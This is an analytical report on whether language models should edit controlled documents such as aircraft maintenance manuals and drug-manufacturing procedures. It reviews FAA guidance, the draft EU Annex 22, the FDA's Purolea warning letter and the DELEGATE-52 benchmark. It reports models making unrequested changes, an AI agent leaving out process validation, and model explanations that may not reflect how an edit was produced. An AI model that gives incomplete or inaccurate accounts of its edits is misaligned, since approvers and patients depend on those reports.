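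**Visible revision dates.** A user should be able to tell quickly that a manual is current. Each page should show the date of its latest revision, or each section or block of information if the manual is one continuous text. Airlines are legally required to display the date, and the FAA amended this requirement in May 2023 to suit electronic manuals. A model that rewrites a whole chapter to change one torque value makes these dates hard to keep accurate. If the software updates the date only on the block named in the request, other blocks the model reworded will show dates that are too old. If it updates the date on every block, the dates no longer help a mechanic find the change.

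**Comparison with the previous version.** The FAA wants revised content to be "readily apparent to the user". Users should be able to compare the new revision with the old one, or the revision information should explain the effect of the change. An explanation alone therefore satisfies this provision, but a comparison is much better when a language model makes the edits, because an explanation can omit changes that nobody requested.

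The organisation should archive superseded text so that it can reconstruct past instructions. The FAA's reasons include tracing how someone repaired an aircraft and investigating accidents. An investigator may need to know which instructions the manual contained on a certain day three years ago. When an organisation moves its manuals to a new system, all the data must stay intact, including archived versions. Using a language model to convert thousands of old pages to a new format would carry the risks of whole-document rewriting.

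**Identical content for all users.** The FAA accepts that a manual may look different on a cockpit tablet and a hangar computer, provided that the content is the same for everyone and users can easily trace it to the source document. Controlling access also helps keep the content the same, and an airline that applies to use an electronic manual system should show how it prevents unauthorised modifications.

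The signing process should identify the information that the signature attests to, give the signer a chance to review it, and apply the signature only to what the signer can review. Nobody should be able to edit the document afterwards without a new signature, much as under Part 11. Limiting the signature to what the signer can review would rule out a system that shows the approver a summary of a model's edits and then applies the signature to a revised manual that the approver cannot open. It would do less to stop an approver who can open all 400 pages from reading only the summary, because the approver only has to be able to review the manual.

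### The circular's legal status and the 2026 draft

The circular is guidance, which the FAA presents as an acceptable way to comply, but not the only one. Some of it repeats binding rules, such as the one on revision dates, and an airline needs the FAA's authorisation to use an electronic manual system. If an electronic signature, record or manual does not follow the guidelines, the FAA may question its validity and notify the company in writing. Under the circular, it is then "incumbent" on the company to correct the problem.

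Two trade associations object to that. ARSA and AEA's *Comments on Draft Advisory Circular 120-78B* (2026), sent on behalf of repair stations and aircraft electronics firms, argues that the FAA can demand corrections only when a company breaks a regulation, and that guidance cannot create a duty to seek the agency's acceptance. The associations also point out that the rules on repair station manuals and records apply equally to any medium. But they call the technical advice on signatures, records and manuals valuable, so a repair station that lets a model edit its manual would be wise to follow that advice whichever side is right about its legal force.

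The associations wrote on 26 February 2026 to comment on a draft of Change 1 to the circular. Under the draft, repair stations and maintenance schools would no longer need a formal authorisation, known as operations specification A025, for their electronic systems. The draft also includes a note that the guidance is not legally binding in its own right and that conformity is voluntary. It replaces pages only in the introductory and administrative chapters, so the five provisions above would not change. Until the FAA issues a final version, the December 2024 text applies. The FAA's online Dynamic Regulatory System shows which version is current.

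### Revision bars and structured manuals

Aviation manuals have long marked changes with revision bars, vertical lines in the margin beside text that differs from the previous revision. The bars show a mechanic who already knows the procedure what is new. But if the author or the model marks only the intended changes, an unrequested change elsewhere will have no bar, and readers will assume that text is the same as before. Placing the bars with software that compares the two revisions avoids this.

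Many manuals are now written as separate modules, which publishing software assembles. Under S1000D, an international specification for technical publications, each data module is a self-contained unit, such as one removal procedure. It has its own identification code, issue number and issue date, and it states which aircraft it applies to. It can also record why it was updated, mark text as added, modified or deleted, and show whether anyone has verified the content.

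This structure suits machine editing in some ways. An organisation can give a model access to only one module, and ordinary software can check that the edited module still follows the required format. But that check would miss a torque value changed from 50 to 500, because the format allows both. One module may also appear in several manuals, so an error in it would reach all of them.

### A model that paraphrases the manual for a mechanic

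All of these rules assume that someone edits a document, but a model can also affect maintenance without editing anything. Suppose a mechanic fitting an aircraft wheel asks a chatbot how tight the axle nut should be. The manual's procedure is to tighten the nut to a high torque while turning the wheel, which seats the bearings, then loosen it and tighten it again to a lower final torque. If the chatbot's summary gives only the high value, a mechanic who follows it will leave the nut too tight, even though the manual is correct.

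Paraphrasing a manual does not change the approved version, so change control does not apply. But section 43.13 requires the mechanic to use the methods in the current manual or other methods acceptable to the FAA. A mechanic who works from a paraphrase meets this requirement only if the paraphrase keeps every step, value, condition and warning that matters, which the mechanic can confirm only by reading the original.

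Under the FAA's provision on identical content, too, a chatbot's paraphrase can't serve as the working instruction. The display differences that the FAA describes arise from things like screen resolution, software and the type of device, whereas a paraphrase replaces the words themselves. Two mechanics who ask the same question may also get different answers. The chatbot's answer could reasonably be treated as an aid to finding manual content rather than as manual content itself, but the mechanic would then have to consult the manual before touching the nut.

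The European rule on work cards leads to a similar result. A summary is not an accurate transcription, and it is a precise reference only if it identifies the exact task in the manual. A card that contained only the model's summary, without identifying the task, would meet neither requirement.

Using the model to search is much easier to defend. The mechanic asks about the axle nut, the model identifies the relevant task, and ordinary software displays the approved text word for word with its revision date. The model can still pick the wrong task, or the right task for a different version of the aircraft, so the screen should also show which aircraft the text applies to. It should display the whole procedure, because quoting one step exactly could omit the lower torque just as a summary might.

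An airline that adds such a tool to its electronic manual system may also need to involve the FAA. Under the circular, the airline's procedures should provide for submitting changes to the system for acceptance before using them. A tool through which mechanics read the manual looks like such a change, even if it doesn't alter the manual's text. The airline should also keep a record of what the tool displayed, because the archived manual alone would not show an investigator what the mechanic had read.

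## The case for keeping language models out of critical documents

The rules now in force for drugs, quality systems and aviation do not mention language models, but the draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice would keep them out of the most important work in drug factories. EU inspectors decided during 2025 to give AI a separate annex while they were revising Annex 11, on computer systems, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The draft is not yet binding, but it is the main official text supporting the view that language models should stay out of critical documents.

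### What the draft excludes and allows

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, published in July 2025, applies to models that are trained on data and used in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, medicine quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are both static, meaning they do not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs. A program that looks at photographs of tablets and accepts or rejects each one could meet both conditions.

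The draft annex excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and states that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". It provides no exception for models that undergo extra testing. A company may use them in non-critical applications if adequately qualified and trained people are always responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose, an arrangement the draft calls "human-in-the-loop". For example, a model could draft the agenda for a quality meeting, and someone who knows the subject would check it. The company may also apply the annex's other principles where they fit.

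The draft introduces the exclusion with the words "Following the above", presenting it as a consequence of the restriction to static and deterministic models. But a language model can be static, because a company can download one and run the same copy for years. Some configurations may also give the same output every time, though how reliably they do so would have to be measured. A language model that met both conditions would still be excluded by name. Either the drafters assumed that every language model varies, or they had other reasons.

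Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency, who leads the drafting, raised two other objections to language models in a December 2025 talk, according to a summary by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation* that the agency has not vetted. He said that they state false things confidently, and that their training pushes them to answer when they should admit ignorance. Making the output repeatable solves neither problem, because a deterministic model could still write the same wrong mixing time into step 14 on every run.

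The draft states requirements but gives very few reasons for them, so readers have to reconstruct most of the argument. That argument rests on three premises, about repeatability, testing and explanation.

### Validation presupposes repeatable behaviour

A company tests a system for a few weeks and then relies on it for years. The test results justify that reliance only if the system keeps behaving as it did during testing. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) calls the validated state "a claim about continuity".

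Suppose a company tests a deterministic model on the change request for step 14 and gets a correct draft. The model will produce the same draft every time it gets that exact request, as long as it and its configuration stay the same. If a model's output varies and it gets the request wrong one time in a hundred, a single test will pass 99 per cent of the time, and ten tests will all pass about 90 per cent of the time. The company could easily approve this model and only discover the error later, in a real procedure.

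The draft requires identical outputs but does not explain why, so the link to validation is an inference. Clause 10.1 supports that inference by putting the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control, where any change means deciding whether to retest.

The premise is too strong as a general rule, though. As Drapeau points out, drug makers already validate laboratory methods and biological tests with variable results by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. A narrower premise still holds, which is that the company must be able to describe the variation and keep it within bounds. That is much harder for text than for a laboratory result, which scatters around a number. Two sentences with hardly any words in common can give an operator the same instruction. Adding one word to "mix for 30 minutes" to make it "mix for about 30 minutes" changes the instruction.

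Providers update hosted models on their own schedule. A drug maker that cannot see a change to the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters cannot decide whether its old test results are still valid. This is probably the most practical argument for keeping language models out of critical documents, but a company that runs its own fixed copy of a model largely avoids the problem.

### Nobody can test the full range of outputs

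Under clause 5.1, test data should represent the full range of the intended use, including rare variations, and under clause 5.2, each subgroup of the data should be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence. The tablet inspector can make only two kinds of error, accepting a bad tablet or rejecting a good one, but an edited procedure can be wrong in ways that nobody thought to list, such as a lost warning, a swapped unit or a "must" that has become a "should".

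Showing that a model rarely makes even one well-defined error takes a large test. Suppose the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that the model makes an unrequested change in fewer than one edit in 1,000. Even if no test edit contains such a change, the company needs about 3,000 edits, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If it treats blending procedures, cleaning procedures and batch records as separate subgroups, it needs about 3,000 for each. It may have to repeat the test after a model update, and the result means little if the test edits are easier than the real ones. A test of this size is feasible for unrequested changes, because software can run thousands of edits and list every difference. It is far less feasible for errors of meaning, because an expert has to read each draft.

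The draft also requires test data that was not used to train the model. Developers train large language models on huge collections of text that a drug maker cannot inspect. Drapeau notes that the drug maker therefore cannot show that its test cases, or nearly identical documents, were absent from the training data. A model trained on the test answers may perform better in the test than at work.

The draft sets out the testing requirements, but the claim that language models cannot meet them is an inference. Taken literally, the claim would also exclude the models that the draft permits, since even a model that inspects tablets will receive photographs that nobody tested. ISPE (2025) objected in its consultation response that testing every possible input is often not feasible, and asked for wording about the full range of use instead. Language models differ from the permitted models because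 their output is open-ended, which makes it hard to say in advance what counts as a failure.

People are also variable and impossible to test exhaustively, and GMP deals with this by training and qualifying them. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, Klimas makes this the main reply to the draft, but concedes that unpredicted behaviour can be more abrupt and more systemic in AI than in people. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake could spoil procedures at every site that uses it, while an author who does so spoils only the procedures they write.

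### Responsibility needs an explanation that someone can check

Clause 8.1 calls for recording, during testing, which features in the data contributed to a model's decision. Under clause 8.2, approval of the test results should include a review of those features, to ensure that the model bases its decisions on relevant features.

A case in Pharmaceutical Online involved an AI tool that a consultant's client had built to propose a risk level for each deviation, meaning a departure from procedure. The quality team approved the proposals one at a time, and each looked reasonable. Only a later comparison across sites showed that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low, although some deserved a high rating. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave lower scores when words such as "sterile" were missing.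 A review of the features it used might have exposed the problem before anyone used the tool at the packaging site.

A reviewer can ask a language model why it changed a sentence, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the edit. Drapeau argues that a plausible account can be worse than none if it creates unearned confidence. The draft's clause on confidence scores, which suggests that a model with a very low score could mark a case "undecided", has a similar problem. A language model's token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so a fluent error can score highly.

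The draft requires features to be recorded and reviewed. It does not state that a person cannot answer for a result without such a record, so that part of the argument is inferred. The premise is also weaker for documents than for classifications. The approver of step 14 does not need to know how the model arrived at "30", because the change request supplies the number and the blending tests support it. An explanation matters more when the model chooses the content, for example by adding a cleaning step that is not in any request.

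### Is drafting a procedure a critical application?

The draft does not mention writing documents, and it defines a critical application only by its "direct impact". ISPE complained that the draft does not explain direct impact, and warned that companies might be too cautious in response. According to McGhee, some reviewers at health authorities also confused the term with an existing phrase, "GMP critical".

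On the permissive reading, drafting step 14 is not critical. The model's text changes nothing in the factory until an expert has reviewed it, the quality unit has approved it and a document controller has released it, so any impact on the tablets is indirect. The draft's examples of critical use are predicting and classifying data, which are quite different from writing prose. For non-critical use, the draft requires a qualified person to be responsible for the suitability of the output, which is much like what authors and approvers already do.

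On the strict reading, drafting step 14 is critical because the mixing time affects the quality of every batch. The approver decides whether the text takes effect, but the model wrote the words that operators will follow. The draft annex supports this reading. It applies only to critical applications, yet clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that feed into a human decision, so an application can evidently stay critical when a person decides. The draft also requires a responsible person for every non-critical use of generative AI. If having such a person were enough to make a use non-critical, the ban would apply only to companies that let a model act without any review.

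The drafting group's own debate also suggests that human review does not take an application out of the critical category. McGhee lists three options the group was considering: keep the ban, allow language models in critical applications with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails, meaning software controls on what a model can do. The group would have little reason to debate the second option if review already took an application out of that category.

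The strict reading therefore seems better for text that sets a process value, an acceptance limit or the content of a batch record. A company that applied the permissive reading to step 14 would be relying on inspectors to give more weight to the approval than to the mixing time. Not every controlled document is critical, however. A procedure for scheduling internal meetings has no direct impact on a medicine, even if a language model drafts it.

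The final text may replace this question. The group was considering language about high-impact, low-detectability scenarios, in which an error would do serious harm and would probably go unnoticed. The change to step 14 has high impact, but an approver who sees a complete diff with one changed value can easily detect a wrong number. An error in a new 40-page procedure is much harder to detect because there is no approved version to compare it with. Under such a test, the same model could be acceptable for the first job and not for the second.

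### The consultation and the 2026 workshop

In February 2026, four months after the consultation closed, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on Annex 22. McGhee gives 5,600, which may include comments on the drafts of Chapter 4 and Annex 11. Paris reported that the group had finished reviewing the Annex 22 comments by April, and that one of the main themes was that the annex should not ban specific technologies outright.

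In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and look instead at a model's impact and how a company could reduce the risks.

EMA held an expert workshop on that question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second. EMA's page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, links the workshop to comments that suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA asked the experts whether guardrails can reliably prevent or catch invented content, how much human oversight is still necessary, and how guardrails stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether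 any critical decisions would be unsuitable for generative AI under every combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA has therefore reopened the exclusion without abandoning it, and a narrower ban remains possible.

Speakers from industry associations led all six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), although EMA had also invited academics and regulators. Industry had asked for the change, so the evidence presented on the open day may favour allowing the technology.

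As of 5 December 2026, neither the report EMA expected from the workshop nor a revised or final Annex 22 appears to be public, so the July 2025 exclusion remains the published draft position. According to Drapeau, the inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. Until then, language models in GMP work fall under the 2011 version of Annex 11, like any other computer system.

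## The case for allowing them under controls

Supporters of using language models on controlled documents accept most of their opponents' criticisms, including that models make mistakes, sound confident when wrong and cannot answer for a document. But they think companies can manage these faults. Some see the model as a drafting tool and think the review and approval that the rules already require are enough. Others think review alone is too weak, so the system must also restrict what the model can do and record what it did. Several writers combine the two approaches.

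### The model as a drafting tool

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that the FDA does not prohibit AI in work covered by good manufacturing practice. In the law firm's view, the key safeguard is a person who oversees, reviews and approves everything the AI produces. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) likewise accepts AI-assisted drafting only if the finished document goes through the company's quality system.

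Hubmayr writes in *What You're Not Told by AI* that a model can draft a specification, propose a procedure or find a precedent, but cannot release a batch, validate a process or "own a regulatory obligation". A model could type the new mixing time into step 14, but the blending expert and the quality unit would still decide whether 30 minutes is right.

On this view, the objection that a model's output varies also no longer applies once a text is approved. Two runs may produce different drafts, but the quality unit approves one exact text, and every operator follows it.

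The argument is strongest on responsibility. Drapeau argues that a person and a model can share the work, but only the person can sign for it. A signature shows who is responsible for errors, but does not by itself help find them.

### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA addressed AI-written documents in warning letter 320-26-58, sent to Purolea Cosmetics Lab and dated 2 April 2026. The agency had inspected the company, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. A warning letter notifies a company of violations that the agency considers significant, but it is not a court ruling or a new regulation.

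According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), Purolea told investigators it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. It had used AI to create its drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. These documents define what a product must be and how staff make it, so an error in one can affect every batch.

The FDA objected that Purolea had not reviewed documents it used AI to help create. A company must check that such documents are accurate and comply with good manufacturing practice, and the FDA cited Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of section 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's approval of such documents.

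The quality unit had also failed to ensure that the firm established or followed procedures, as section 211.22(d) requires. It had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs went out (211.22(a)) or that the firm had adequate production and process controls (211.100(a)).

Purolea had also distributed drugs without process validation, which Section 211.100 requires as evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product of the required quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. The FDA gave this as an example of overreliance on AI.

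The firm had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for work such as writing procedures, "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA based this demand on sections 211.22 and 211.100 and on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats drugs made without good manufacturing practice as adulterated. Because the demand covers recommendations, it applies to an agent's advice about which tests are necessary as well as to its drafts.

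The FDA also asked the firm to explain how it would verify the quality of drugs still on the market and to commit to notifying the agency before it restarted production. It advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and evaluate its corrections.

### How much one letter can show

The letter is good evidence that the FDA accepts AI as a drafting aid. The agency could have told Purolea to stop using AI, but it set a condition for using it again. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), also concluded that the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to AI drafting. The FDA did not ask for repeatable output, software limits on edits or a log of the firm's instructions to the agent, though Part 11 may still require some of these controls where a company keeps its records electronically.

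The letter shows much less about whether review works, because Purolea had not reviewed the documents. It does not identify a specific error in them, although Richardson called the output "completely inaccurate". It also concerns documents that the firm created with AI, so it does not show what happens when a model changes one line of an approved procedure.

Purolea's other failings make it even harder to generalise from its case. The investigator found insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and the loading dock door opened directly onto the manufacturing area. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A firm in this state might well have written poor procedures without AI. According to Hubmayr, this was the first FDA warning letter on manufacturing practice to cite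 inappropriate use of AI, and as of early December 2026 there does not appear to have been another.

The firm's reply about process validation does expose a weakness in relying on human reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't know about a requirement won't notice that it is missing, and Richardson thought nobody at Purolea knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. Hubmayr warns that a procedure can look clean and professional while omitting something fundamental. A competent quality unit would know about process validation, but it could still miss a smaller omission, such as one cleaning instruction dropped from a 40-page draft.

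### Controls beyond review

Hubmayr attributes part of the problem to automation bias, the tendency to check less carefully when a machine's output looks complete and authoritative. Drapeau adds that reviewers see the finished text but no reliable record of how the model produced it. Studies can test whether reviewers often miss errors for these reasons. If they do, asking for another signature may not help much.

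One remedy is a closed system, which Richardson recommends so that the manufacturer knows the inputs and the source material. For step 14, the model might work from the approved procedure, the change request and the blending results, with no access to the open internet. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and the model answers from them. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* argues that the principles companies use for visual inspection can also apply to these systems.

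Software can also limit the edit itself by checking each draft against an edit contract, which states what the edit may change. If the contract allowed changes only to the mixing time and the version details, the software could block any draft that changed anything else.

The company would also need a record of what happened. Hubmayr suggests that drug companies ask their contractors how the quality record shows that a person reviewed the AI's output before it entered the quality system, and what happens when the model or its prompts change. These questions matter even to a company that never uses AI, because it remains responsible for the drugs its contractors make for it.

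Drapeau would test the reviewer and the model together, and compares this to how makers of sterile drugs test their operations. In an aseptic process simulation, operators run the full process with a growth medium in place of the drug, which tests the room, the equipment and the operators' technique together. Drapeau wants companies to qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and to reassess the qualification when any of these changes.

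Such a test could include known errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and put the reviewer under realistic time pressure. A tablet maker could give its blending expert 50 drafts, some with a wrong mixing time or a missing warning, and count how many errors the expert found. The company would then have evidence of how well review works instead of assuming that it does. Repeating the test could become expensive if the company used a hosted model that its provider updated every few weeks.

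Companies also need evidence that software controls work. For its 2026 workshop on draft Annex 22, EMA asked experts what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on guardrails. It also asked what should happen when a guardrail fails, what risks arise when an outside supplier runs it, and whether controlling the risks could take so much effort that a company should not use the model for certain critical work.

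A company that limits editing still needs the expert and the quality unit, because even perfect limits could not establish that 30 minutes is the right mixing time.

### The risk-based arguments put to EMA

In October 2025, ISPE asked EMA to allow language models in critical applications, a use the draft annex would prohibit. Under ISPE's proposal, companies would have to evaluate the models rigorously, justify their use on the basis of risk and keep them under control. ISPE objected to the draft's division of all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees. It cited international guidance on risk management, whose revision EMA had led, and a related document that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

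This is a reasonable objection for controlled documents. A graded system could let a model change the number in step 14 under strict limits but not write new sterilisation procedures.

ISPE also wanted the amount of human review to depend on the criticality of the process and the amount of testing. Automated monitoring could flag unusual results for experts, so that they would not have to check every result. That may suit a model that inspects thousands of tablets, but it fits procedures poorly. The quality unit must still approve procedures however well a model does in tests, and the FDA told Purolea that a person must clear "any output".

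ISPE's suggested measures for generated text include relevance, coherence and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A procedure with one wrong mixing time could still be relevant and coherent, so a company would also need to compare the text exactly with the approved version. ISPE's main argument for changing the draft was that the restriction would hold back innovation, which justifies looking for safe uses but doesn't show that a particular use is safe.

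Industry associations repeated the request to European regulators on 4 February 2026, according to EMA meeting notes (2026). They wanted language models allowed in critical applications "if supported by a robust risk-based framework". They also asked for templates, checklists and examples, and for rules that considered smaller companies' needs. The regulators took no position and warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because so much depends on context.

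That would leave companies to design many of the controls themselves. Small firms may find this hardest because, although they have the most to gain from a model that seems reliable on the rules, they may have the fewest people able to spot its errors.

### The EMA and FDA principles

On 14 January 2026, the EMA and the FDA jointly released ten principles for using AI in drug development. The principles are not formal guidance for industry (Bleifer, 2026, *FDA and EMA provide guiding principles for AI in drug development*), but they signal what future guidance may contain.

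EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence during a drug's life cycle, including manufacturing. That scope would include using a model to analyse the blending results that support a longer mixing time, but probably not using it to type the new time into step 14. The principles therefore support AI drafting only indirectly.

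The ten principles favour a risk-based approach. Validation and oversight should match the risk, and the AI should have a clearly defined role. None of the principles excludes language models or requires identical outputs. The eighth calls for assessing the complete system, "including human-AI interactions", which fits Drapeau's proposal to test the reviewer and the model together. The principles also call for traceable documentation and periodic re-evaluation, but they set no pass mark and do not specify what a reviewer must check.

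### ISPE's guide to AI

ISPE (2025) published a 290-page guide to AI in July 2025, the same month as the draft annex. The guide belongs to the GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice) series, which many drug and device makers use when validating computer systems. It is voluntary and covers technologies from simple rule-based programs to large language models.

In Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, two of the guide's leaders, Brandi Stockton and Martin Heitmann, say the draft annex draws clearer lines around acceptable uses, while the guide applies a risk-based approach to all of them. EMA later listed Heitmann on the draft agenda for its workshop as leader of the validation session.

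*New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025) describes a guide that covers a system from the first idea to retirement. Under the guide, testing includes people's judgement of whether the system is usable and suitable, and monitoring continues once the system is in use. The guide also covers what to do about incidents and how to divide responsibilities between a company and its suppliers.

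For step 14, a company following this approach might define the model's job as "replace the value named in the change request" and test the model on past changes. It would then track how often reviewers had to correct the drafts. Giving the model a wider job, such as rewriting whole procedures, would require a new assessment.

Stockton and Heitmann also advise companies that retire a model to keep the model and its inputs and outputs traceable for later assessment. This advice supports the case for detailed records, but it may be difficult to follow with a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw the model.

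The case studies Stockton and Heitmann mention cover inspecting finished medicines, analysing laboratory data, detecting tooth decay in images and using language models to summarise drug safety information. The last is the closest to document control, but summarising a text is a different task from changing one value and leaving everything else as it was.

### Benefits claimed and benefits measured

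Supporters expect models to speed up drafting, make documents more consistent and find the other documents that a change affects. Stockton and colleagues list greater efficiency among the aims of AI projects but do not measure it at a named company. They also cite an estimate that 80 per cent of AI projects fail, but it covers AI projects in general and does not measure how often document editing succeeds.

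Accounts of actual use are also limited. Hubmayr reports that the industry is rapidly piloting AI for documentation, handling deviations and writing specifications. The consultancy EY says generative AI went from theory to deployment in less than two years, while companies still debate whether it pays. ISPE reports that when it launched its guide, one of its leaders considered much of the industry to be in the early stages. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), based on interviews with experts, recommends small pilots in which investigators use a model to challenge their conclusions about deviations but make the decisions themselves.

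None of this is measured evidence that a named drug maker, airline or ISO 9001 company edits controlled documents faster or better with a model. The claims come largely from consultants, software suppliers and writers of industry guidance, many of whom stand to gain from wider use. Stockton and Heitmann, for example, are consultants, and the guide's core team included software company executives as well as staff from manufacturers such as Roche.

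A model would save little time on step 14, because an author can change "20" to "30" in a minute, and assessing, reviewing and approving the change take much longer. It could save more time on a new procedure or a change that affects 40 documents, but the reviewers would then have more drafts to read. If they are already the bottleneck, faster drafting may only lengthen the review queue.

A model could use the same term for a piece of equipment throughout a library of procedures, but it could also introduce new inconsistencies. Where the wording must be identical, a template or search-and-replace is more reliable.

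Finding the documents affected by a change is probably the most promising use. A search for "20 minutes" would miss a training sheet that tells operators to blend for "a third of an hour", but a language model might find it. A person can check each document the model lists, and a company can measure how many the model misses by running it on past changes whose affected documents are already known.

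Companies could measure drafting in a similar way, by comparing documents drafted with and without a model on the time from request to release and the errors found before and after approval. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the human error rate in the work they want to automate.

### Where the two camps disagree

Both camps want a person to be responsible for a controlled document. They part on five questions:

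1. **Do models change only what the request calls for?** If they often alter other text, the reviewer of step 14 has to check the whole procedure for the sake of one number.
2. **Must the same request give the same result?** The draft annex requires identical outputs in critical applications, while those who see the model as a drafting tool care mainly that the approved text stays the same.
3. **Do reviewers catch a model's errors?** The case for relying on existing review and approval depends on this.
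4. **Can software confine an edit to what the company approved?** If so, a company could prevent many errors before a reviewer saw the draft.
5. **What must the audit trail record?** The old text, the new text and the approver's name may be enough if the model is only a drafting tool. People who want tighter control would add the model's version, its instructions and the drafts that reviewers rejected.

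## Whether models change only what they are asked to change

Language models often change more than they are asked to, especially when the edit is large. In tests published in 2026, leading models usually made small, clearly specified changes correctly but sometimes altered something else too. They did far more damage when reorganising a whole document. Most change requests are small, but the best-known test measures reorganisation.

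### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

DELEGATE-52, a test that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, measures the damage language models do when they edit documents. Such damage is hard to measure because someone normally has to write out the correct result of every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

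The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and crystallography. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the model does not need. Each field has its own program that compares the content of the final document with the original. Changing a recipe's 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

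The researchers put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, with each round trip starting from the previous one's output. The table shows the three best models and an older one for comparison. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
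| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about half. Results varied widely by field. Seventeen models preserved Python programs without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

In individual runs, a model would often return the document almost intact for several round trips and then lose ten points or more in one, although the average scores fell steadily. These large failures caused at least 80 per cent of the total loss for every model. Gemini had a large failure in the first round trip in 6.5 per cent of its runs, and at least one by the tenth in 38 per cent. Several good edits in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good. The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

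GPT 5.4 scored lower on longer documents. Laban and colleagues tested it on versions of the same documents at different lengths, in five fields. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on the 1,000-token versions and 59.9 on the 10,000-token versions. Irrelevant files also lowered its final score on the main test, from 77.8 to 71.5. A company can act on both findings by giving the model only the section it has to edit and the evidence it needs.

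Four OpenAI models all scored lower when given tools to read files, write files and run code. They lost six points on average, although GPT 5.4 lost only about three. This is surprising, because a model with tools can change one line without retyping the rest. With tools, the models read two to five times as much text, and they often retyped files anyway. GPT 5.4 did so, without running any code, in about half of its edits.

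### Why the losses do not simply multiply

Compounding the loss from the first round trip overstates how much these two models lost over a long chain of edits. If every round trip had preserved 96.8 per cent of what it received, as Gemini's first did, about 72 per cent (0.968¹⁰) would have remained after ten, but Gemini's measured score was 80.9. The same calculation predicts 55 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus, but it scored 73.1.

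One reason is that an average hides differences between documents. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4 per cent of what remains in each round trip, so the average after one round trip is 96.8 per cent. After ten, the first half is still intact and the second is down to about 52 per cent, which gives an average of 76 per cent. Compounding the 96.8 per cent average over ten round trips would give 72 per cent.

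The benchmark may also underestimate the damage models would do to a procedure, because successive revisions of a procedure are rarely the same edit. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers used some pairs more than once, and models do less new damage when they repeat an edit. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 finished at about 87 when it repeated a single pair throughout and at about 67 when the pairs varied.

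### How change control alters the picture

Under change control, a model should not make 20 edits in a row without review. Each revision starts from the approved version, and a draft that reviewers reject does no lasting harm. The score after two edits is therefore a better guide to the risk in one revision than the score after 20.

An error that the reviewers miss becomes part of the next approved version. It is then very hard to find, because the diff for the following revision compares the new draft with a text that already contains the error, and so doesn't mark it as a change.

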